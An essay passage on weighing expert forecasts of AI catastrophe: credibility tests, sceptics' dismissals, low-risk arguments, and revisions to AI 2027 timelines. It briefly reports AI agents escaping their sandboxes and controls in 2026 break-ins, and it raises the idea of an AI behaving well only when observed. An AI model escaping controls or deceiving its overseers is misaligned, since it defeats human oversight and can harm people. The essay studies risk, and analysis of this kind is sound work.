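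Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a 2023 statement on AI risk signed by more than 300 AI scientists. The statement, as quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It), calls for making the risk of extinction a global priority. A scientist who puts the risk at 2% could sign that, so the signatures are good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously but no evidence that they think extinction is nearly certain.

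### How can a layperson choose between experts?

Most people cannot judge the technical arguments. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence they can use instead: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson who cannot check an expert's premises may still notice whether one side answers the other's objections. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to this test when they complain that opponents dismiss their concerns without much counterargument. Some opponents do, but critics such as Kraus and the reviewer in The Argument have answered the pair's book in detail. Goldman also cautions that a quick and fluent answer may show only that someone debates well.

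Counting experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to predict a catastrophe when one is coming as when one isn't. One such prediction should double a listener's odds of catastrophe, and ten independent predictions would multiply them by 1,024. But if nine of the ten experts repeat the first, all ten still only double the odds. Goldman shows that even someone who copies a colleague only 80% of the time adds nothing if they are equally likely to copy true and false opinions.

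Many people in AI safety learned the case for concern from the same few writers, including Yudkowsky, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. Those who have examined the arguments critically and still agree do add some evidence. Unworried researchers also influence one another. Field found that many AI experts were unfamiliar with a central part of the case for concern, so some sceptics may have absorbed their confidence from colleagues.

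Credentials give little support to a forecaster who is 99.99% certain. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. Three people are a small sample, though, and Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are not claims of near certainty.

When discussing experts' interests, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An interest that influences a whole field is harder for outsiders to notice, because the other experts they might consult share it.

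Selection can have a similar effect even if nobody's judgement is biased. Worried people tend to go into safety work, and people who think the danger is remote are more willing to build powerful systems. Even if researchers formed their opinions at random and then chose jobs to match, safety researchers would be more worried than capability researchers. The Bayesian Investor review suggests that leading an AI company may take some recklessness as well as unusual competence. The sorting is incomplete, since some worried people, such as Evan Hubinger, work at AI companies in the hope of making the technology safer. But it still means that neither group's average opinion is a neutral reading of the evidence.

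Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction like that, so a listener has to judge the forecaster by other predictions. In the late 1990s, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky argued that powerful nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would by default wipe out humanity. That mistake is relevant because he was reasoning from theory to extinction by an untested technology, as he does about AI, but he was so young that it is weak evidence about his judgement now. In the worried side's favour, specialists in the 2022 tournament were less surprised than superforecasters by how fast AI progressed. This supports their views on speed, but is much weaker evidence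 on whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

### One's own opinion and the state of the field

Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether AI will cause human extinction, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers think of it. A forecaster answers a primary question by stating a credence, and a secondary question by reporting how widely other experts share that credence. A forecaster can be badly wrong about extinction and still describe other experts' views accurately.

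Hinton has in effect given two estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, his independent personal assessment is above 50%. The 10–20% he usually gives in public takes account of people he knows who think the danger is smaller. The lower figure follows something like Elga's advice. People would need to hear both figures to know how dangerous the evidence looks to Hinton himself and how far the opinions of others have moved him.

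Surveys would also become misleading if experts reported only their adjusted figures. The ten invented experts gave estimates from 0.1% to 90%, with a median of 3.5%. If each moved halfway towards the group's mean before answering, their estimates would run from 9% to 54% and the median would rise to almost 11%. The experts would appear more united and more worried, although none of them had learned anything new about AI.

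An honest speaker therefore gives their own credence, says whether it already allows for other people's opinions, and describes what other experts think. Yudkowsky might say that he expects catastrophe with more than 95% probability, that the median at a recent gathering of people who work on the risk was 25%, and that the median AI researcher in 2023 said about 5%. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.01% should quote the same two medians. Listeners who can't assess the arguments would then at least know that the speaker's estimate was unusually high or low.

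## When is a public dismissal of AI catastrophe overconfident?

People who dismiss AI catastrophe rarely give a probability, so listeners have to judge their confidence from their wording. Most dismissals mix four claims: that the evidence for catastrophe is weak, that the risk is low, that there is no risk, and that talking about it does harm. A speaker could make some of these claims and think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction.

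| Claim | Could someone who gives extinction a 5% chance also make it? |
|---|---|
| The evidence is weak | Yes, because weak evidence doesn't show that the danger is small |
| The risk is low | Perhaps, if they count 5% as low |
| The risk is nil | No |
| Talk of it does harm | Yes, because even a true warning can do harm |

Only the claim that there is no risk requires near certainty. Dismissals are often overconfident because the speaker makes that claim with arguments that support only a weaker one.

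### Who claimed what

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS in September that there was "a 0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). The date makes this claim easier to defend, since even a worried forecaster might put most of the risk after 2030. Huang also called concerns about AI safety legitimate, but many viewers will have understood him to be ruling out catastrophe altogether.

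In a June 2023 essay quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" because AI is not a living being shaped by evolution. He set no date, and if he is right, the risk of such a decision is zero however capable AI becomes. But the case for concern doesn't depend on evolved instincts. A chess engine didn't evolve, yet it defends its queen. Andreessen's argument also doesn't cover people who use AI to kill.

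Yann LeCun comes close to claiming that the risk is nil. In an October 2026 interview with Fortune, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, slightly misapplies the phrase "zero concerns", which in the article refers to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their controls. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) keeps the two subjects separate. People can also be unworried about an event without giving it a probability of zero, as most are about an asteroid impact.

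Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science". Ng deserves credit for giving a number that others can test. But although one in 10 million is formally a claim of low risk, it requires almost as much confidence as a claim of zero.

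The title of computer scientist Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* makes a stronger claim than his argument does. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence, and that anyone who could is "many, many key technical innovations away". He then writes of such machines, "We don't even know if they're possible", which is a reason for doubt but leaves open that they are possible. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the companies' present conduct and wants the government to intervene.

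Gary Marcus thinks that AI is unlikely to cause human extinction soon but likely to cause lesser disasters. In "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030", published on 10 September, he doubts that machines will try to take over "anytime soon" but presumes that superintelligence will exist eventually. In a 2023 interview, he described how people could use AI to cause an escalation ending in nuclear war, then added, "Extinction? I don't know" (Briefly, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). By October 2026, he was warning that AI would cause deaths (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

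Readers on the other side can also read too much into Marcus's words. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes another post, in which he called Jacob Coxon's thread "disconcerting (and plausible)". It takes this to mean that the extinction warning was "not implausible", but Marcus was referring to Coxon's account of how people at the companies think.

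The science writer Philip Ball mostly argues that the evidence is weak and that talk of AI catastrophe is harmful. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere, but thinks Hubinger's number was "plucked out of thin air" and that such claims can hide real dangers such as fraud and deepfakes. Three weeks later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that the real counter-argument concerned "the framing" and not the probabilities. A criticism of framing may be sound, but it cannot justify the headline's claim that we won't die from AI.

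On 14 September, President Donald Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" in a post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). He described the hoax as the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" and that robots would march into cities. Hardly any researcher who warns of catastrophe predicts marching robots. Trump also called himself a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

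Trump's tone had changed by November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, though he still opposed "any form of robust regulation". These later remarks are hard to reconcile with his first, since a hoax would not need guardrails. He never gave a probability in any of these remarks, so we can't tell from them how far his estimate moved.

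### The strongest case for low risk

The most developed case comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of extinction probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but over decades and under human control. They first separate progress in AI methods from building useful products and from people's adoption of them. Methods can improve within months, but adoption takes much longer because organisations have to rearrange their work, and regulators and customers want proof before they trust a machine with anything dangerous. Factory owners, for example, needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them.

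Narayanan and Kapoor then distinguish intelligence from power. To do great harm, a system needs access to money, machinery or weapons, and people decide how much access it gets. They can limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other hazardous technology. A company would also test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. An AI that would strip the planet for metal when told to make paperclips would probably have misinterpreted many smaller orders first, so nobody would have put it in charge of anything important.

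This argument works well against the cruder stories of disaster, but less well against an AI that behaves well in minor tasks because it is being observed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to handle that problem during development. Testing before release also does not protect against a system that escapes during the test, as OpenAI's models did before the Hugging Face break-in.

A second part of the case is that intelligence can do only so much by itself. Moderna's scientists settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time between. A superintelligent designer could have saved only the first few days. Much of science and industry has similar delays, because cells take time to grow and factories take time to make things. Some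 things, such as the weather a month ahead, may be impossible for any mind to predict in detail. The vaccine comparison is less reassuring about weapons, though, because someone who wants to release a dangerous virus has no reason to run safety trials.

The third part is the difficulty of killing everyone. Marcus complains that, even granting that an AI is superintelligent and hostile, he has never seen opponents of AI give a sophisticated explanation of how it would do this. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, some of them on remote islands. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate overheating of the planet. They found extinction immensely hard to bring about but could not rule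 it out. They thought that an AI would need, among other things, a way to keep running after its human maintainers were dead.

This last argument applies only to extinction, because an AI would not have to find the people on the islands to take permanent control of society. A sceptic who relies on the difficulty of killing everyone should therefore say "extinction is unlikely" and give a separate estimate for a permanent loss of human control.

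### How low can the case bring the probability?

A sceptic who finds all this convincing, and thinks AI cannot cause extinction if the argument is right, still has to allow for a mistake in it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper partly about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. The calculation is the same as for a sceptic who gives some weight to a peer. Someone who is 95% sure of the argument, and would put the risk at 10% if it were flawed, arrives at an overall risk of 0.5%. That is close to the median superforecaster's 0.38% in 2022, so an estimate in this range can be reasonable.

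Ng's figure of one in 10 million requires much more confidence in his argument. If the risk is again 10% in the case where the argument fails, he can allow only a one-in-a-million chance that it is flawed. If the risk in that case is only 1%, he can allow a one-in-100,000 chance. Arguments about how companies, governments and future machines will behave are not that reliable. Ng might reply that the risk would be tiny even if his main reasons were wrong, but he would then need a second argument that was nearly as secure and did not depend on the first.

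### Which arguments bear on the probability?

**The failings of present systems** are relevant evidence. Newport explains that the agents behind the summer's break-ins are ordinary programs that repeatedly ask a language model for the next step towards a goal, carry out its answer and ask again. Newport says they become dangerous when developers give them hacking tools, remove the model's restrictions, leave out safety checks and let them run for days without supervision. Millions of programmers use more restricted agents, and OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. This is good evidence that today's coding tools are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But Hubinger, who also considers present models low-risk, was forecasting what later systems might do.

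To lower that forecast, a sceptic has to show that the failings will last. Newport argues that they will, because language models' abilities are narrower and more uneven than their makers' announcements suggest, and enlarging the models won't be enough. This argument bears directly on the probability, but it is a prediction about technology, and sceptics have a mixed record on such predictions.

LeCun's account of the July break-in is harder to interpret as reassurance. He blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test software, and calls the incidents "totally preventable". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, adds that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and could have stopped the models at any time if they had been paying attention. This is evidence that the models could have been stopped, but the companies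 still didn't prevent the incidents. Forlini mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who cites the same poor grasp of security as a main reason AI may do "great harm to the world". The incident is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk only if one expects the companies to become more careful.

**Past false prophecies** justify some initial doubt. According to a subheading in Ball's article, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and prophets have been announcing the end of the world for millennia. But counting failures cannot justify a very small probability. Someone who knew only that a thousand prophecies of doom had failed might reasonably give the next one about a one in a thousand chance. To reach one in 10 million, they would need about 10 million failures. The count is also biased, because nobody would be alive to record a prophecy of extinction that came true.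 And most of those prophets claimed a revelation, so they are a poor comparison for people with arguments about machines that companies are trying to build.

Arguments about **the speaker's motives** mostly don't address whether warnings of AI catastrophe are true. Ng told the Senate forum that large companies encourage fear to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. When Ng made a similar remark in 2023, Elon Musk answered that the danger came from computer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, restates the theory that the warnings are marketing, while LeCun calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Knowing which of the two is right about sales would not show a reader whether the warnings are true.

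In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) flatly denies that catastrophe is coming ("It is not coming") and claims that everyone telling the story "is selling you something". Huang infers a similar motive from his own disbelief, saying that because the claims make "no sense to me", the people who make them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". This assumes the claims are false, which is what he needed to show. His opponents could make an equally weak argument about him, since Nvidia profits when companies buy chips as fast as they can.

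Motives matter to people who have only a speaker's word as evidence. Someone who raised their estimate from 1% to 5% because Hubinger sounded worried, and then decided that Hubinger was pretending, should go back to 1% but has no reason to go to zero.

**The harm done by warnings** is also a separate question from the probability of catastrophe. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. If so, journalists should cover those subjects more, but that doesn't change the probability of extinction. Attention to one danger doesn't have to exclude the other. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act names both disinformation and loss of control in a single paragraph on systemic risks. False reassurance can also do harm, as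 it did before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy.

### The sceptics' record on what AI can do

Several prominent sceptics have made predictions about AI's abilities that others can now check. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By March 2023 GPT-4 could answer questions about situations like this.

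That same month, in slides for a talk at New York University, LeCun gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but its assumption about errors was wrong, because newer systems can often notice a mistake and go back. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours.

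Marcus has a similar record. In November 2021, he argued in Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* that models like GPT-3 were "not actually the right solution" for general intelligence, and advised researchers to stop focusing only on them. Four months later he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In 2022 he also predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that computers can check. With three years left, that prediction already looks likely to fail. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991, on 18 October, and a computer-checkable version of the proof existed the next day.

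Newport's prediction was more cautious. His August 2025 New Yorker article, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, took seriously the possibility that progress would now be gradual. On 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Newport published his argument about the limits of such agents the next day.

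The sceptics have been right about other things. Marcus said in 2021 that the tendency of such models to produce toxic text was "never going to be solved", and developers still cannot make their models behave reliably. Models' abilities also remain uneven. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its staff on any task drawn from its work. Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow adoption, and so far they also look right. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that only 16% of American employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026.

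Mistakes about AI's abilities do not show that AI will cause a catastrophe, since a machine can prove theorems without wanting or controlling anything. How much these mistakes should change sceptics' minds depends on why they thought the risk was low. Someone who relied on the weakness of language models has lost much of that support and should have raised their estimate since 2022. Someone who relied on slow adoption, or on the difficulty of killing everyone, has much less reason to change theirs. In either case, people who were sure about a technology and turned out to be wrong within a year or two have little justification for 99.99% confidence about its next few decades.

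Marcus's success doesn't clearly support a dismissal of AI catastrophe. If developers can't make models behave reliably, those models may be less useful and therefore spread more slowly, which would lower the risk. But an unreliable system with access to important machinery is more dangerous than a reliable one.

### Burden of proof and tiny probabilities

Sceptics who are asked for a probability can reply that the burden of proof falls on the people who predict an unprecedented disaster. Nobody can prove that a technology will never kill everyone, and if sceptics had to do so, any sufficiently frightening story would win. This is a fair rule for debate and for making law. Courts use a similar rule when they acquit a defendant because the prosecution hasn't proved guilt, even if the jury thinks there is some chance the defendant is guilty. A sceptic who finds the arguments for catastrophe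 unconvincing can likewise say "not proven" without further argument. But a sceptic who says "it is not coming" is making a forecast, and that carries a burden of proof too.

A second reply concerns tiny probabilities of vast harm. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a problem he called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the stranger names a large enough number, multiplying it by even a minute probability seems to make paying worthwhile. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed. Sceptics suspect that warnings about AI likewise use the size of the disaster to make up for the lack of evidence.

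The suspicion is justified when someone argues that even a one-in-10-million chance of extinction should dominate policy. With eight billion people alive, Ng's figure amounts to an average of 800 deaths over a century, far fewer than many ordinary hazards cause. The expected toll becomes enormous only if we count future generations. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, and one ten-millionth of that is a billion. People can reasonably refuse to base government policy on such a calculation, especially when the probability is itself a guess.

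The comparison with Pascal's mugging works only if the probability of catastrophe is minute, and few people who warn about AI argue from probabilities that small. The median superforecaster's 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths among people now alive. The 5% that AI researchers typically gave would imply 400 million if all of it were for extinction. Regulators would not license an aircraft or a power station with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone nearby. A sceptic who makes the comparison therefore first needs some other argument that the probability is minute.

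## How should a near-term forecast be revised in public?

Anyone can check near-term forecasts of AI capabilities within a year or two, so forecasters soon have to revise them. The most closely watched revisions are to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work with Thomas Larsen and the superforecaster Eli Lifland, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The scenario came out on 3 April 2025, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

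In the story, AI takes over programming at a leading American company in early 2027, speeds up the company's research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and an AI whose goals differ from its makers' kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people survive. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that if such an AI took over, he gave less than a 50% chance that it would kill everyone, and that many of his co-authors had been close to 50%. The dates they have revised are for AI's abilities, not for human extinction.

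### The most likely year and the median

The authors chose 2027 because it was about the most likely year (the mode) for the breakthrough. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates for AGI when AI 2027 was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. They defined AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

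An invented forecast shows how the mode and the median can differ by years:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 12% | 49% |
| 2030 | 9% | 58% |
| 2031–2040 | 24% (2.4% a year) | 82% |
| Later or never | 18% | |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, though the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that 2027 will pass without AGI. The median is early 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. A reporter who used the mode to write "AGI in 2027" one year and the median to write "AGI in 2030" the next would describe a three-year delay, even though the forecaster had changed nothing.

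The median also moves later as years pass without AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the forecaster removes the first row and scales up the others so that they again add up to 100%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 47.5%, and the median moves more than a year and a half later, to late 2031, even though the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive in 2027.

### The coverage in January 2026

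Kokotajlo moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August 2025, and to December 2030 by the following January. In the nine months to January 2026, Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2035. Neither can have put much probability on 2025, so the passing of time explains only a small part of these changes. Kokotajlo's explanation was that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

Newspapers covered the new forecasting model that the group published on 31 December. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and explained later in the same sentence that the delay concerned AI that could write code by itself.

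In its January post, the AI Futures Project identified three kinds of error in the coverage:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with a date calculated from middling assumptions in the new model. The Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median.
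- The same four publications attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the model's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

Comparing median with median, or mode with mode, gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median had moved two to three years, and his mode had moved from 2027 to about 2028 or 2029. Readers of the group's own blog were also confused. When one praised the shift from 2027 to 2031 for automated coding, an author replied that "for me the shift is more like from 2027 to 2029" (AI Futures Project).

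The authors accepted some of the blame, admitting that they had not reported their old medians or new mode "very prominently". On the day of publication, Alexander had explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and that the story stayed in 2027 because this was still his mode and changing the story would be annoying. But the scenario's front page had no such note until 22 November 2025. The new model's website named Lifland as the source of its assumptions, but most journalists were interested in Kokotajlo, so the authors have since made Kokotajlo's assumptions the default.

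The group wrote to each publication's general contact address. Only one replied, and it denied any error, according to a comment below *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

### What critics said about the title and the model

The title led to much of this confusion. The front page called the scenario "our best guess" and gave its goal as "predictive accuracy", so readers had good reason to take 2027 for the authors' forecast. Alexander suggested thinking of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that only about a fifth of possible futures would move faster, a very different claim that few people who heard only the title would have guessed. Lifland told AXRP that the name had drawn more attention to the date than the authors expected. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they began, and moving the whole story would have been a lot of work, but they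 could have given their medians in a one-line subtitle.

Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction. Its authors accept that most of its details are unlikely, and Lifland recalled putting a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% on the particular goals they wrote for the AI. They chose concrete details because vague predictions are hard to dispute or check. But detail can make a story seem more probable, as naming a cause probably did in the AI Impacts survey.

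A more technical criticism came from a computational physicist who blogs as titotal and who checked the code behind the 2025 dates. The model used METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all the doublings that will ever happen is:

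4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of human work would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that could do an hour. The authors had given this kind of curve a probability of about 40%. titotal found another curve that fit the same data about equally well but predicted time horizons of only a few months in 2030. A graph the authors had shared to illustrate their forecast also turned out not to come from the model.

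The authors paid titotal $500, corrected several mistakes and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the criticism would not move their median much, then changed this to say that it might. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model. Lifland still thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. titotal showed that the calculations gave little support to 2027 but deliberately offered no replacement, so the criticism was more a reason for wider uncertainty than for any particular later date.

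### The revisions of 2026

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The best score on a standard programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%. They judged that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, but they thought this a worse indicator and put the less flattering figure first. They also graded METR's time horizon against both the mistaken graph and a corrected one. Progress was at 66% of the mistaken graph's pace and 104% of the corrected one's, so reporting only the second figure would have made their original forecast look better than it was.

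Any such average can hide large differences between its components. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that AI's speedup of programming, which drives the whole story, was only 17% of what they had predicted.

The authors then moved their dates forward again:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reason for the change |
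|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had continued a fast trend in METR's measurements, and Kokotajlo was so impressed by one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, that he also lowered his threshold. He had thought AI would need a time horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers, and now thought one year would be enough. A new threshold can change a forecast date as much as new data can, so the update was right to list the two separately.

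In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They also made all their dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically possible. Their earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for possible government restrictions, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none.

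The condition separates a forecast about technology from one about politics. This matters especially for the AI Futures Project, which has campaigned since July to delay superintelligence until 2040. If the campaign succeeded, the project's unconditional forecasts would look wrong. But the change makes the new dates harder to compare with the old, because ignoring possible delays brings a date forward even if nothing else has changed. The condition could also become an excuse for a missed forecast, since no company ever goes quite as fast as it could. The project could prevent this by announcing in advance how much of a slowdown would void the forecast, and by publishing an unconditional date beside it.

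The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. If nobody deliberately slows development down, all the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the best human ones with no AI. Their probabilities of AGI arriving before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. As recently as August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

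The authors are frank about the failure of the previous forecast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. The authors consider several explanations and say they could not reach strong conclusions. But they rely heavily on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. The post's full headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", also repeats the original title's fault of giving the year without the condition or the odds.

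### How other forecasters did

Company leaders have made bolder claims with less explanation. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In January 2026, he said in Davos that this might happen that year and would happen no later than 2027. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Critics later said this had not happened. He replied that October that it had, at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Most listeners had probably not thought he meant only a few companies.

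AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts both predictions as misses. Of the five well-known forecasts it had settled by September, only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. This record makes AI forecasts look far too optimistic, but the site collects "the loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and it counts a forecast that comes true a month late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true.

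The writer Benjamin Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which measured how far 18 months of forecasts were from the outcomes. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. OpenAI published its agents' solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of success in July 2025, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

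Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He gives two reasons for the error. He had been unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misunderstood how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both explanations gave him something specific to correct, and he reports that his forecasts improved once he did.

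Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the overall result fits the view he already held. Most of the misses also have the same cause, a period of unusually fast progress. They show that forecasters underestimated progress over these 18 months, but not that they will underestimate it over the next 18. None of the results tests whether advanced AI will be dangerous.

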